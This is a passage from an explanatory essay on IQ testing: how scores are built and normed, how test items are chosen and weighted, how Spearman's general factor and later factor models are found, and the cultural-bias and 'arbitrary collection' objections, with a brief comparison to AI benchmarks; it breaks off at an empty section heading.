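# Can intelligence be measured without value judgements? Cultural bias in IQ tests, the "arbitrary collection of abilities" objection, and AI capability scores

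## What an IQ score is, and three things "value-free" could mean

An intelligence test is a set of mental tasks that an examiner gives under standard conditions and marks by standard rules. An IQ score expresses a person's rank on the test against a reference population, on a scale with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation (a measure of how far scores typically lie from the average) of 15. Schools, clinics and employers have used such scores for about a century, and critics have disputed their meaning for much of that time. Some critics hold that the tasks favour people from certain cultures. Others hold that "intelligence" is only a name for whatever mix of abilities the test makers chose. The same dispute now extends to AI, whose developers compare systems using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li point out in *Making Intelligence*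 (2023) that a benchmark is built much like an IQ test, in that somebody chooses the tasks and how to score them, and sometimes weights them to produce one overall ranking.

### From Binet's scale to the modern score

The French psychologist Alfred Binet and the psychiatrist Théodore Simon published the first widely influential intelligence test in 1905. They wanted it for the narrow purpose of deciding which pupils belonged in the special classes that Paris was about to open for children who could not keep up. Binet (1905), in *New Methods for the Diagnosis of the Intellectual Level of Subnormals*, proposed comparing a child's present intellectual level with that of normal children. He declined to say whether a child's backwardness was inborn or to predict whether it would last. The examination took at most twenty minutes, with about two minutes for each task. In the easiest tasks, the child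 followed a lighted match with the eyes or told a piece of chocolate from a block of wood. In harder ones, the child pointed to the longer of two lines, repeated three digits, or found the heavier of two identical-looking boxes.

Binet thought these tasks should bring out one faculty above the rest, judgement, or the good sense with which people adapt to circumstances, because of its importance for practical life. Memory mattered much less to him. He described a girl whose memory far exceeded his own but whom he placed in one of the lowest classes of intelligence. Francis Galton, the English scientist who had tried to measure intelligence before him, thought it depended on the sharpness of the senses, as Minton (1998) recounts in his *Introduction* to the 1905 paper. Binet answered by pointing to Helen Keller, who was blind, deaf and very intelligent. The two men would have ranked the same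 people in different orders without either making a mistake in his measurements.

Binet thought that two people's intellects could not be compared directly, as two lengths can, so he called the result "a classification, a hierarchy among diverse intelligences", which would serve as a measure in practice. From 1908 he sorted the tasks by age. He assigned a task to age seven if about two thirds to three quarters of normal seven-year-olds passed it. A child who got as far as eight-year-olds ordinarily do had a "mental age" of eight, whatever their actual age.

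Lewis Terman, a psychologist at Stanford University, turned Binet's test into a general ranking. The Paris questions and age norms had worked poorly with Californian schoolchildren, according to Macmillan's *Early and Modern Tests of Mental Abilities*, so Terman added tasks, tested about 1,000 children, and rearranged the tasks and pass marks until the median child of each age scored at that age. He wanted to use the test much more widely than Binet did. In *The Uses of Intelligence Tests* (1916), he wanted schools to promote pupils chiefly on intellectual ability and large employers to hire psychologists to screen applicants, and he expected research to find the minimum score for success in each leading occupation. He also hoped that testing would help to stop "feeble-minded" people from having children. Whether tasks that identify a struggling seven-year-old can also rank competent adults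 is an empirical question, which Binet did not need to answer for his narrower purpose.

Terman reported results as a quotient, following a suggestion of the German psychologist William Stern:

IQ = (mental age ÷ actual age) × 100

A six-year-old who performs like an average nine-year-old gets 150. The formula fails for adults, because average performance on the tasks stops rising in the middle teens. An ordinary forty-year-old with a mental age of 16 would get 40. Wechsler's *The Measurement of Adult Intelligence* (1939) presented the first scale that anyone had built specifically for adults, and David Wechsler, an American psychologist, also gave up mental age in favour of what New World Encyclopedia's *David Wechsler* calls the deviation quotient. Modern tests use this kind of score:

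IQ = 100 + 15z, where z = (x − m) ÷ s

Here x is the person's raw score, m is the average raw score of people of the same age in the reference group, and s is the standard deviation of their scores. Suppose the reference group averages 50 points with a standard deviation of 10, and someone scores 64. Then z is 1.4 and the IQ score is 121. Test publishers adjust raw scores to follow a bell curve, on which 121 is higher than the scores of about 92 per cent of the population. If the reference group had averaged 58 instead, the same 64 points would give a z of 0.6 and an IQ score of 109. An IQ score therefore shows where someone ranks relative to other people. It does not measure an amount of intelligence, so a person with a score of 120 does not have 20 per cent more intelligence than a person with 100.

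The reference group is a set of people whom the publisher has tested. For the WAIS-5 of 2024, the current version of Wechsler's adult test, Pearson collected norms in 2023 and 2024 from a sample of 2,020 people (Pearson, 2025) and matched the sample to the census on five demographic variables. As the textbook publisher OpenStax stresses, norms record what a group knows and set no standard for what it should know, but someone still has to decide which group supplies them.

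### Correlation, reliability and validity

A correlation is a number between −1 and 1 that measures how closely two quantities go together across people. It is the average, over everyone measured, of each person's z on one quantity multiplied by their z on the other. Height and weight correlate positively because taller people tend to be heavier. Terman found a correlation of 0.48 between his pupils' IQ scores and their teachers' ratings of their intelligence, so either set of figures accounts for about 23 per cent (0.48 squared) of the variation in the other.

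Reliability is the consistency of a measure. A bathroom scale that reads 70 kilograms each time the same person steps on it is reliable, even if the person weighs 75. For tests, psychologists often express reliability as the correlation between two sittings by the same people. Reliability limits how precisely anyone should interpret a score. With a reliability of 0.96, the typical error is 15 × √(1 − 0.96), or 3 IQ points.

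Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what its makers say it measures. An arithmetic test written in long, difficult sentences has poor construct validity because it also tests reading. Predictive validity is the correlation between test scores and a later outcome, for instance between scores at age eleven and exam grades at sixteen.

High predictive validity does not establish construct validity. Parents' income may also predict examination grades, and nobody would call it a measure of the child's intelligence. How well a test predicts performance in an activity is a matter of fact, but somebody has to decide which activities are important enough to count. The psychologist Arthur Jensen, whom Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li quote, tied the validity of IQ tests to how well they predict performance in some "larger, more important sphere of activity".

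Construct validity is harder to check, because there is no better measure of intelligence to compare the test with. When teachers' ratings disagreed with Terman's test, he reviewed the cases and concluded that the teachers were usually wrong, because they compared older pupils with younger classmates without allowing for age. He may well have been right. But if the test maker uses the test to correct the teachers, their ratings are no longer an independent check on it. The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould made a related complaint about later written tests, in a passage that appears in New Learning Online's *Gould on the Mismeasure of Man*. The makers of those tests showed that scores correlated with scores on Terman's test and inferred that the new tests measured intelligence. The correlation is good evidence that both tests measure much the same thing, but it doesn't establish what that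 thing is.

### Two separate objections

The cultural bias objection concerns comparisons between people. Binet's 1911 scale required nine-year-olds to give change from twenty sous. A child who had never handled money might fail from lack of practice rather than poor reasoning, so the score would understate the child's ability. Terman's American version replaced the sous with nickels and dimes, which helped children in California but not children unfamiliar with American coins.

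The objection that the abilities form an arbitrary collection would arise even if every child who took the test had the same cultural background. Binet's tasks for fifteen-year-olds included repeating seven digits, finding three rhymes for a word and interpreting a picture. He mixed his tasks because he thought intelligence had many aspects. A critic can agree with him about that and still argue that the total score only adds up results on different tasks, without measuring any single thing.

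Either objection could be correct without the other. Even if there were a single mental ability that every task drew on, testing it in French on children who speak only Breton would not allow a fair comparison. Conversely, a score that added up height, hearing and grip strength, each measured with the same accurate instruments in every country, would be free of cultural bias but would not correspond to any one property of a person.

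The charges of arbitrariness and cultural bias need different evidence. Psychologists extract a general factor (the single statistical variable that best accounts for what scores on many mental tests have in common) from correlations between tasks. These correlations are evidence about whether the collection of abilities is arbitrary, but they would not show that the Breton children got a fair test. That requires comparing how the test works in different groups. So strong correlations between tests don't rebut the charge of cultural bias, and finding one culture-bound question doesn't show that there is no general ability.

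### What "value-free" could mean

Calling intelligence testing "value-free" could mean any of three things. A measure is *neutral in definition* if people can decide what it covers without making a value judgement. It is *neutral across groups* if the same score means the same thing regardless of the test taker's culture or population. It is *neutral in execution* if, once someone has settled the tasks and the scoring, the result does not depend on what anyone wants it to be.

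A thermometer is neutral in all three ways. Heat flows from warmer bodies to cooler ones until their temperatures are equal, so we can say what temperature is without judging which temperatures are good. Twenty degrees means the same in Lima as in Oslo. A nurse's expectation of a fever does not affect the reading. Someone chose where to put zero on the Celsius scale, but that choice is a convention, not a value judgement, and switching to Fahrenheit does not change how warm any body is relative to another. The IQ scale's mean of 100 and standard deviation of 15 are conventions of the same kind, so objections to them do not show that IQ scores depend on value judgements.

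A cost-of-living index is a more awkward case. Statisticians choose a basket of goods, give each a weight, and track what the basket costs. Suppose rents rise by 10 per cent, electronics fall by 5 per cent and other prices don't change. The cost of living rises by 4.5 per cent for a household that spends half its money on rent and a tenth on electronics, but stays the same for one that spends a tenth on rent and a fifth on electronics. Both figures are correct, so a single national figure requires a decision about whose spending counts and how much. If the statisticians weight by total spending, rich households count for more than poor ones. The index is therefore not neutral in definition, and the same published number can mean different things for a pensioner and a student. It can still be neutral in execution, since two honest clerks with the same basket and the same prices will get the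 same answer. It also reflects real changes in prices.

IQ tests have their best claim to neutrality in how they are given and marked. Binet once had three teachers examine the same five children using whatever questions they liked. The teachers hardly agreed, and one gave two children different marks for an identical answer because she had already decided that one was brighter. Standard questions and a standard answer key remove much of this inconsistency and bias, whatever the key contains. In Binet's 1908 scale, children were shown pairs of drawn faces and had to say which face in each pair was prettier. Any examiner can mark that question consistently, but the answer key contains somebody's judgement of beauty, and a child who disagrees loses the point.

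Few questions are as blatant as this one, so the argument about definition is about the whole set of abilities chosen. Binet put judgement first because it matters in practical life, and a statistician puts rent in the cost-of-living basket for the same sort of reason. When critics demanded a definition of intelligence before anyone measured it, Terman replied, borrowing from Stern, that physicists had measured electric currents long before they understood what electricity was. This is a good reply, but the physicists had several independent ways to detect a current, such as the heating of a wire and the deflection of a compass needle, and the results agreed. If different sets of mental tasks similarly converge on one quantity, the test maker's opinion about which abilities matter may not affect the result. If they do not, the choice of tasks determines what the score measures, just as the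 choice of basket determines what a cost-of-living index measures.

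## How test questions are chosen and turned into a score

Before anyone writes a question, the test maker has to decide which abilities to test. Riot IQ, which sells an online test, describes the modern procedure in *The Science Behind IQ Tests* (2026), in which test makers use a theory of intelligence to choose the abilities, the number of subtests (groups of similar questions with their own score) and the kinds of task. Earlier test makers borrowed more freely. According to the philosopher Akbay (2025), in *Psychometric Intelligence Research*, Wechsler made his adult test of 1939 largely out of tests that the US Army already had. A theory gives a better reason to include a memory subtest than that the army used one, but someone still has to choose that theory over, say, one that gives more room to practical judgement.

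### Which questions survive the trial

Terman added 40 tasks to Binet's 54 and tried the tasks out on children. Examiners wrote down most of the children's answers word for word so that he could mark them again under a stricter or looser standard. He needed three rounds of marking and rearranging before he was satisfied with the scale.

A question that everyone passes or everyone fails cannot help to rank people. If 50 out of 100 children pass a question, it separates 2,500 pairs (50 × 50) in which one child passed and the other failed. If 90 pass, it separates only 900 (90 × 10). Test makers therefore prefer questions of medium difficulty, with some easier and harder ones to tell apart the people at either end. This makes sense for ranking, but an ability can drop out of the test because nearly everyone has it. Following an ordinary conversation takes considerable intellectual ability, yet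 a question that tested only this would not help to rank healthy adults. A driving examiner, who wants to know whether each candidate can drive safely, has no reason to drop a manoeuvre because everyone performs it well.

Results on each question also have to agree with results on the rest of the test. Binet kept a task if older children passed it more often than younger ones, and if children he knew on other grounds to be bright passed it more often than dull children of the same age. Terman instead used the test's own total, dividing the children of each age into three groups with IQ scores below 90, from 90 to 109, and of 110 or more. He rejected a task unless the top group passed it decidedly more often than the bottom group. He wrote that a task that met this condition "stands or falls with the scale as a whole". Test makers now usually calculate the correlation between each question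 and the total score for the same purpose.

Keeping only the questions that correlate best with the total score gets rid of bad ones, such as an ambiguous question that confuses the best pupils as often as the worst. But the total depends on what the writers put in the pool. Suppose a pool has 80 questions about words and 20 puzzles about shapes. The total mostly reflects knowledge of words, so the puzzles will tend to correlate less with it, and the test maker will throw out more of them. If the pool had 80 puzzles and 20 word questions, the test maker would tend to throw out more of the word questions. Some critics go further and claim that this kind of selection produces the positive correlations between mental tests.

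Correlation with the total score is also not enough to make something a question about intelligence. The online notes *IQ, and Mental Testing More Generally* discuss why test makers should not ask people whether they agree with political slogans and mark them down for conservative answers. If conservative answers went with lower scores on the rest of the test, these questions would meet Terman's condition. Test makers would rightly refuse to include them, because agreeing with a slogan is not a mental ability. But they would be relying on their idea of what a mental ability is, not on the correlation.

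Defenders answer that, among mental tasks, the content hardly matters. Charles Spearman, the British psychologist who proposed the general factor, called this the "indifference of the indicator". As Riot IQ explains it, every mental task measures intelligence to some extent, and the better tasks have a high loading (here, the correlation between a task and the general factor). Vocabulary questions and puzzles about patterns have loadings of up to 0.80. Warne (2025), in *Are Intelligence Tests' Contents Trivial?*, quotes a critic, Kwate, who asked why it should count as intelligent to notice that a drawing of a lamp lacks its light bulb. On Spearman's view, the task doesn't have to be impressive, just as a harmless rash can be good evidence of a serious disease. This answer is fair if different tasks all indicate a general factor and if that factor deserves to be called intelligence.

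### Questions on which boys and girls differed

In Terman's 1916 data, girls scored 2 or 3 points higher than boys at most ages up to 13. Boys did better at arithmetic problems and making change, while girls did better at repeating digits, finding rhymes and tying a bow. Terman thought the overall gap was too small to matter in practice. He also thought it was probably real, because teachers' ratings and progress through school also favoured girls.

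For the 1937 revision, however, he and his colleague Maud Merrill analysed the results for each sex separately. In a passage that Akbay quotes, they explained that this was a basis for dropping tests that were "relatively less 'fair' to one sex than the other".

Such choices can create or remove a gap in average scores. Suppose boys' pass rate is ten percentage points higher on some questions, and girls' pass rate is ten points higher on others. Boys and girls will have the same average score on a test with 30 questions of each kind, but boys will average two more correct answers if 40 questions favour boys and 20 favour girls.

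Terman and Merrill had a reasonable case for dropping tasks on which one sex did much better. Girls may have had more practice than boys at tying bows, for example, and a task that rewards such practice is a poor measure of general ability. But calling a task unfair because one sex does better at it assumes that the sexes are equal in whatever the task is supposed to measure. So if test makers have removed questions to equalise the sexes' scores, equal averages on the finished test are not evidence that men and women are equally intelligent, though there may be good evidence for that elsewhere.

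Terman treated social class differently. In 1916, children whom teachers placed in the "superior" social class scored about 7 points above the middle group, and those in the "inferior" class about 7 points below. He attributed most of these gaps to inborn ability and insisted on one scale for all classes. He had some evidence for his view, including teachers' rankings and progress through school, but the same sort of evidence had favoured the girls. A gap in scores alone is not enough to tell whether the groups really differ or the test is faulty. Modern test makers have statistical checks that compare people from different groups who have the same overall score, which works better than looking at the raw gap.

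### Weighting the subtests

After choosing the questions, the test maker has to combine the subtest scores. Suppose Ana scores 130 on a verbal subtest and 90 on a spatial one, while Ben scores 100 and 115.

| | Verbal | Spatial | Average with equal weights | Average with weights of 1 to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 130 | 90 | 110 | 100 |
| Ben | 100 | 115 | 107.5 | 111.25 |

With equal weights, Ana is ahead. If the spatial score counts three times as much as the verbal one, Ben is ahead, with (100 + 3 × 115) ÷ 4 = 111.25 to Ana's (130 + 3 × 90) ÷ 4 = 100. They tie when the verbal score has 5/11, or about 45 per cent, of the total weight. A publisher would stretch these averages to restore a standard deviation of 15, but that would not change who comes first.

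No fact about either person settles which weights are right. Ana is better with words and Ben is better with shapes. Even if we knew every answer they gave, how quickly they gave it and what their brains were doing at the time, the evidence would be consistent with both rankings. To say who is more intelligent overall, we have to decide how much of one ability makes up for a lack of the other, and that depends on the comparison we want to make.

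A test maker could choose the weights that best predict some outcome, but predicting law examination results would probably favour Ana's strengths, and predicting engineering drawing results would favour Ben's. Equal weights are also a choice, though people tend not to argue about them. Spearman's followers would weight each subtest by how strongly it reflects the general factor. This might justify the weights without depending on anyone's purposes, if the factor itself does not depend on which subtests were included.

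The weights matter less when abilities are correlated. If Ana beat Ben on both subtests, she would come first under any positive weights. If scores on two subtests follow bell curves and have a correlation of r, the chance that one of two randomly chosen people beats the other on both is 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π. At a correlation of 0.5, two-thirds of pairs would therefore keep the same order under any positive weights. For the remaining third, whoever sets the weights can decide who ranks higher.

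A score can also give some abilities more weight than others without anyone stating the weights. Terman's 1916 scale, later known as the Stanford-Binet, gave credit in months of mental age. A single vocabulary list earned credit at six levels, from age eight to "superior adult", for a total of 22 months. Wechsler, who worked in a New York hospital, objected that the scale relied too heavily on language. Akbay explains that it could lead examiners to class people as mentally deficient when they had trouble expressing themselves or spoke English as a second language.

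### Norms, ranks and equal steps

An IQ score also depends on who is in the reference sample. Terman drew his main sample from schools in districts of average social status and left out children born abroad. An immigrant child's score therefore showed where the child would stand among American-born pupils. That may be useful to a Californian school, but it is narrower than the word "intelligence" suggests. For the adult levels, Terman used 30 businessmen, 150 itinerant unemployed men, 150 delinquent adolescents and 50 high-school students, an odd group for estimating what the average adult can do. He and Merrill later spent ten years revising the test and collected a larger and more representative sample, according to a contemporary notice of *Measuring Intelligence*, their guide to the new version. Time reported in 1937 that some 250,000 Americans, mostly schoolchildren and young offenders,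 had taken the old version in the previous year.

Wechsler's change from mental age to standard deviations fixed a fault in the ranking. Under the old formula, someone who stayed two standard deviations below average for their age would have had an IQ of 76 at age six, 81 at ten and 84 at fourteen, and would have seemed to be catching up even though their rank hadn't changed. He chose the size of the new unit for convenience, setting an IQ of 90 at the score that cuts off the lowest quarter of people, which makes the standard deviation about 15.

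But a good ranking does not guarantee that equal differences in IQ score are equal differences in intelligence. For example, four people with IQ scores of 85, 100, 115 and 130 might get 20, 30, 34 and 36 questions right on a 40-question test with mostly easy questions, and 8, 12, 18 and 30 right on a test of the same length with mostly hard ones. Both tests put them in the same order, and if everyone else keeps the same order too, converting ranks to a bell curve gives the same IQ scores from either test. But the people scoring 85 and 100 differ by ten questions on the easy test and four on the hard one, while those scoring 115 and 130 differ by two on the easy test and twelve on the hard one. To know which pair differs more in intelligence, we would need to know how much intelligence each question takes, and nobody has a separate way to measure that.

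If intelligence followed a bell curve in the population, equal gaps in IQ score would be equal steps in intelligence. Terman and Merrill recognised that they could check this only with a scale that had equal units, and that they could make such a scale only by assuming the curve. They compared this, in words that Akbay quotes, to "lifting oneself over the fence by one's bootstraps". Quinn McNemar, who analysed the data from their revision, observed that test makers could produce many different distributions of scores by changing the difficulty of the questions.

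Ranks are enough to pick the ten highest-scoring pupils, but not to show that a teaching programme helped weak pupils more than strong ones because it raised the weak by ten points and the strong by five. Even Ana's average of 110 assumes that points above 100 on one subtest can make up for the same number of points below 100 on another. The psychologist Joel Michell, who thinks measurement requires an attribute with amounts that add together, has called psychometrics a "pathological science". Hood (2013), in *Psychological Measurement and Methodological Realism*, argues that some of psychometricians' methods make most sense if they believe that what they measure is real, and he grants that this may give Michell's charge some basis. If psychometricians claimed only to rank people's performances, they would not need their points to represent equal amounts of anything.

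Someone also has to decide how to label the scores. Terman found no gap in his data between normal and "feeble-minded" children, and compared drawing a line between them to sorting people into short and tall. He still drew one for adults, at a mental age of 11, or an IQ of about 68. This replaced an older definition based on whether people could manage in society, which he considered too dependent on time and place. The new definition was easier to apply consistently, but where Terman put the line could now change a person's life.

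### The charge that validation is circular

Ken Richardson, a British psychologist and long-standing critic of IQ tests, has called test construction "a reformatting exercise", in which test makers turn teachers' rankings of pupils into rankings by test score. Akbay extends this criticism to the whole field and calls the problem "degenerate bootstrapping". Bootstrapping means starting with a poor instrument and a poor idea of what it measures, and using each to improve the other. It worked for temperature, where early instruments responded to air pressure as well as heat, and physicists learned to separate the two as they understood both better. Akbay thinks IQ testers improved their instruments without a similar gain in understanding, because they checked the tests against things that were not independent of the tests.

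Henry Goddard, who translated Binet's scale for American use, doubted it until the scores agreed with his assistants' opinions of the children in their institution. In 1919 Terman cited agreement between examiners as evidence that the test was valid, although it shows only that the test is reliable. He and Merrill then judged the 1937 scale by how well it matched the 1916 one. Wechsler objected to validating one test against another, as Gould did later. He also asked how school progress could validate a test that Binet had designed to improve on teachers' judgements. But as Akbay points out, Wechsler used the same kinds of evidence for his own scale.

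Defenders can reply that IQ scores might have failed to match later outcomes. The person marking a school exam normally doesn't know the pupil's IQ score, and nothing in how the IQ test is built guarantees that exam marks will correlate with IQ scores. The psychologist Gottfredson bases construct validity on a range of findings, including which tasks draw most on the trait, what makes it rise or fall, and how well it predicts success in life. Lubinski (2025) claims that no field in the behavioural sciences is more "pragmatically effective" than the measurement of abilities.

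This reply defeats the strongest version of Richardson's charge, that a score is nothing but a teacher's opinion. It is weaker evidence that the tests measure intelligence in general, because they may measure whatever schools teach and reward. School examinations contain similar tasks, and many occupations require people to pass them. If schools also place pupils by IQ score, as Terman wanted, high scorers may get better teaching, which would help make the prediction come true. Job performance is less directly tied to schooling, and Akbay puts its correlation with IQ at only about 0.2, which would account for 4 per cent of the variation. Defenders often cite higher figures after correcting for errors in the performance ratings, and some say that the correlation is stronger in more complex jobs. Richardson and Norgate (2014), in *Does IQ measure ability for complex cognition?*, dispute that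 last claim.

Independent tests could also have disagreed, but it matters how psychologists respond when one does. Alan Kaufman based a children's test on theories of how the brain processes information, instead of the usual list of abilities. According to Akbay, critics faulted it for not measuring the broad abilities in the field's leading classification. That may have been fair, since a new thermometer that disagrees with all the others is probably broken. But physicists can usually find out why a thermometer disagrees by examining how it works.

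Brain scans offer a more independent check. In 1988 Richard Haier and colleagues found that people with higher scores showed less brain activity while solving pattern puzzles. But in later studies, men who were better at mathematics showed more activity on mathematics questions, and high scorers used some brain networks more when tasks got harder. Akbay objects that researchers judge such brain measures by how well they match IQ scores, so the measures cannot then confirm that the scores are right. He has a point, but any physical difference that goes with the scores is still informative, because there might have been none. A theory of what high scorers' minds do differently would be stronger support if it could predict when the tests will mislead before anyone looks at the scores.

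## How a general factor is found, and whether it depends on the tests chosen

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests seem quite different. Someone with a large vocabulary, for example, will probably be better than average at mentally rotating shapes. Every test correlates positively with every other, a pattern psychologists call the positive manifold. Spearman proposed in 1904 that a single general factor, g, explained it. If he was right, g could supply weights for comparing Ana and Ben that do not depend on anyone's purposes.

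### Spearman's model

Spearman treated a pupil's mark in English as the sum of a general part, which helps in every subject, and a specific part, which helps only in English. With every score expressed in standard deviations above or below the average, the model for any test is:

score = a × g + s

Here g is the person's level on the general factor, a is the test's loading, and s is the specific part, including luck on the day. Spearman assumed that the specific parts are unrelated to g and to each other. On this assumption, someone with a special gift for English is no more likely than anyone else to have a special gift for mathematics.

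These assumptions determine how strongly any two tests correlate, since a correlation is the average product of two such scores. For tests 1 and 2, the product is:

(a₁g + s₁)(a₂g + s₂) = a₁a₂g² + a₁gs₂ + a₂gs₁ + s₁s₂

The average of g² is 1, because g has a standard deviation of 1. Each of the other three terms is the product of two unrelated quantities, so each averages zero. The correlation is therefore a₁ × a₂, the product of the two loadings.

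Suppose that vocabulary has a loading of 0.9, arithmetic 0.8, pattern puzzles 0.7 and memory for digits 0.6. The model gives six correlations:

| | Vocabulary | Arithmetic | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 0.72 | | |
| Puzzles | 0.63 | 0.56 | |
| Memory | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.42 |

A researcher sees only the correlations and has to work back to the loadings. For vocabulary, 0.72 × 0.63 ÷ 0.56 = 0.81, which is the square of 0.9. With three tests, this calculation usually gives some answer whether or not the model is true. A fourth test makes it possible to check the model. There are three ways to divide four tests into two pairs, and for each way the researcher multiplies the two correlations together:

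- vocabulary–arithmetic and puzzles–memory: 0.72 × 0.42 = 0.3024
- vocabulary–puzzles and arithmetic–memory: 0.63 × 0.48 = 0.3024
- vocabulary–memory and arithmetic–puzzles: 0.54 × 0.56 = 0.3024

Each of these products, known as tetrads, contains all four loadings once, so they must be equal if the model is right. They could easily have been unequal. For example, if vocabulary and arithmetic correlated at 0.80, perhaps because both tests involved a lot of reading, the first product would be 0.336 and no set of four loadings would fit the table.

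The square of a test's loading is the share of its variation that g accounts for. Here the squares are 0.81, 0.64, 0.49 and 0.36, so g accounts on average for 57.5 per cent of the variation. On real intelligence tests the figure is more often about a third, according to the statistician Cosma Shalizi's *g, a Statistical Myth* (2007), a well-known critique of the general factor.

Even if the model is right, nobody can calculate a person's g exactly. Four scores give four equations, but there are five unknowns, g and the four specific parts. Someone who scores high on all four tests may have a high g, or an ordinary g and four high specific parts. The best possible estimate from these four tests would correlate with g at 0.94.

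Spearman's model was wrong. In larger and more varied sets of tests, psychologists found that the products did not match. Two memory tests, for example, usually correlate more strongly with each other than their loadings on g predict. Shalizi credits Spearman with a properly scientific theory, because data could refute it and did. Defenders of g now make the weaker claim that g is the largest of several factors.

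### Why a general factor always turns up

Factor analysis is a family of methods for summarising a table of correlations with a few factors. A close relative of these methods looks for the weighted sum of scores that varies most from person to person, under the rule that the squares of the weights add up to 1. Statisticians call this sum the first component. For two tests with weights w₁ and w₂ and a correlation of r, its variance (the square of its standard deviation) is:

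w₁² + w₂² + 2w₁w₂r

If r is 0.3, weights of 0.6 and 0.8 give a variance of 1.288, while weights of 0.6 and −0.8 give only 0.712. With more tests, each pair contributes a term equal to twice the product of its two weights and its correlation. If all the correlations are positive, mixing positive and negative weights makes some of these terms negative, so the sum that varies most must have weights of the same sign, which we can take to be positive. This holds for any table of positive correlations, whatever was measured.

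The first component also tends to be large. If ten tests all correlate with each other at 0.3, it accounts for (1 + 9 × 0.3) ÷ 10, or 37 per cent of the variation. Shalizi generated tables of correlations for five imaginary tests, drawing each number at random between 0 and 1. Across a thousand tables, a single factor accounted for an average of 47 per cent of the variation. In his first table, however, the loadings of two tests implied a correlation of 0.52, but the actual figure was 0.24. So random positive correlations easily produce a large general factor, but they do not usually pass Spearman's check.

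### Rotation and reification

When there is more than one factor, different descriptions can fit the same data perfectly. Suppose we have two verbal tests and two spatial tests. Tests of the same kind correlate at 0.65, and a verbal test correlates with a spatial one at 0.33. The table below gives two ways to account for these correlations.

| | First description: general factor | First description: verbal-versus-spatial factor | Second description: verbal factor | Second description: spatial factor |
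|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each verbal test | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.21 |
| Each spatial test | 0.70 | −0.40 | 0.21 | 0.78 |

To get the correlation between a verbal and a spatial test, we multiply their loadings on each factor and add the results. The first description, which has a general factor, gives 0.70 × 0.70 − 0.40 × 0.40 = 0.33. The second, which has no general factor, gives 2 × 0.78 × 0.21 = 0.33. The two descriptions also give the same correlations between tests of the same kind. Moving between them is called rotation, because it amounts to turning the axes of a graph while the points stay where they are.

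The American psychologist Louis Thurstone preferred to place the axes close to clusters of similar tests. In 1938 he reported seven "primary mental abilities": verbal comprehension, word fluency, number, spatial visualisation, associative memory, perceptual speed and reasoning. Gould later emphasised this work in *The Mismeasure of Man*. He accused believers in g of reification, which means treating an abstraction as if it were a thing, and argued that a factor is unlikely to be a real thing in the head if a statistician can remove it by rotating the axes.

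The psychologist Eric Turkheimer makes a similar argument in *The Fundamental Intuition* (Cato Unbound). If abilities vary in more than one dimension, people's scores are like places on a map. Lines of longitude help locate places, but the Greenwich meridian is a convention that a conference chose in 1884, not a physical feature of the Earth. In his view, psychologists likewise defined g as the direction that accounts for as much of the correlation between tests as possible, and then claimed to have discovered it.

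Defenders reply that rotation hides g without removing it. If Thurstone's factors are allowed to correlate, we can give each verbal test a loading of 0.81 on the verbal factor and zero on the spatial factor, and the reverse for each spatial test. This description is simpler than either of those in the table, but the two factors must then correlate at 0.51. That correlation also needs explaining, and a general factor one level up can explain it. Thurstone came to think that a hierarchy with g at the top might be the best description. Shalizi objects that the top factor need not be an ability, since separate skills could correlate because some children grow up with better food and less illness.

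Turkheimer's comparison of g to the Greenwich meridian rightly warns against inferring g directly from a table of correlations, but it makes g sound more arbitrary than it is. The first component, the direction in which scores vary most, is more like the long axis of Great Britain, which surveyors would find in the same place wherever they had put zero longitude. But that axis would point in a different direction if the map included Ireland. The first component likewise depends on which tests are used, so we need to know how much it would change with other tests.

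### The hierarchy of abilities

Most psychologists who study mental abilities now arrange them in three levels. The American psychologist John Carroll developed this scheme by reanalysing more than 460 sets of data. Narrow abilities, such as memory span, are at the bottom. Broad abilities, such as short-term memory, processing speed, visual processing and long-term retrieval, are in the middle, and g is at the top. Psychologists have combined Carroll's scheme with earlier work by Raymond Cattell and John Horn to form the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model. Cattell's main contribution was to distinguish fluid reasoning, which people use on unfamiliar problems, from crystallised knowledge, which they pick up from their culture.

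Carroll fitted a model of this kind to the 29 tests in the 1989 edition of the Woodcock-Johnson, an American battery (a set of tests given together). The tests' loadings on g ranged from 0.28 to 0.78. The g factor accounted for 59 per cent of the variation that the tests shared, and nine broad factors together accounted for the rest.

The evidence for the broad abilities at the middle level is weaker than the evidence for the general factor at the top. *Exploratory and hierarchical factor analysis of the WJ-IV Cognitive at school age* examines a later edition of the same battery, which its publisher says measures seven broad abilities. When the researchers extracted seven factors, only those for processing speed and working memory matched the publisher's scheme, although the general factor was clear. A school that plans lessons around a child's "visual processing" score may therefore be relying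 on weaker evidence than one that uses the overall score.

Among broad abilities, fluid reasoning is usually the closest to g. Floyd, Reynolds and colleagues (2013), in *Are the General Factors From Different Child and Adolescent Intelligence Tests the Same?*, fitted eight models to children's tests, and in four of them could not statistically distinguish fluid reasoning from g. But among single tests, the highest loadings often belong to vocabulary and general knowledge, which people learn from those around them. One explanation for this is that people with better reasoning learn more. Sarraf, Woodley of Menie and colleagues (2026), in *More than "just 1 g"?*, consider the evidence for that explanation weak and propose instead that there are two general factors, one of which arises from knowledge tests.

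### The "arbitrary collection" objection

Critics object that test makers decide which tasks count as mental tests and drop those that correlate poorly with the others. The algebra then guarantees, they argue, that any set of tasks that survives will have a general factor. So g shows only that the test makers have put together a set of positively correlated tasks, and people with other ideas about what matters would have ended up with a different g. Some textbooks include the view that whoever chooses the questions defines intelligence.

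The choice of tests can change the first component. Suppose one publisher's battery has eight verbal tests and two spatial ones, and another's has two verbal and eight spatial, with the same correlations as before. In the first battery, verbal tests load 0.82 on the first component and spatial tests 0.51. In the second, these figures are reversed. The two batteries' first components correlate at only 0.66, so they would rank about 27 per cent of pairs of people in opposite orders.

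A hierarchical analysis reduces this problem. If the eight verbal tests are first combined into a single verbal factor, verbal ability doesn't gain extra influence on the general factor just because it has more tests. But a battery with no memory tests cannot have a memory factor, so the general factor may still depend on which broad abilities the test maker includes. Even Jensen, probably the most prominent modern defender of g, accepted that no method yields exactly the same g from different tests. He attributed this to imperfect sampling of the possible tasks.

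Cattell and Horn, two of the psychologists the standard model is named after, also raised this objection. According to Johnson and Bouchard (2005), supporters of Cattell and Horn's theory argued against a general intelligence mainly because they believed each battery would have its own general factor. Researchers can test this by giving several batteries to the same people.

### Several batteries, one group of people

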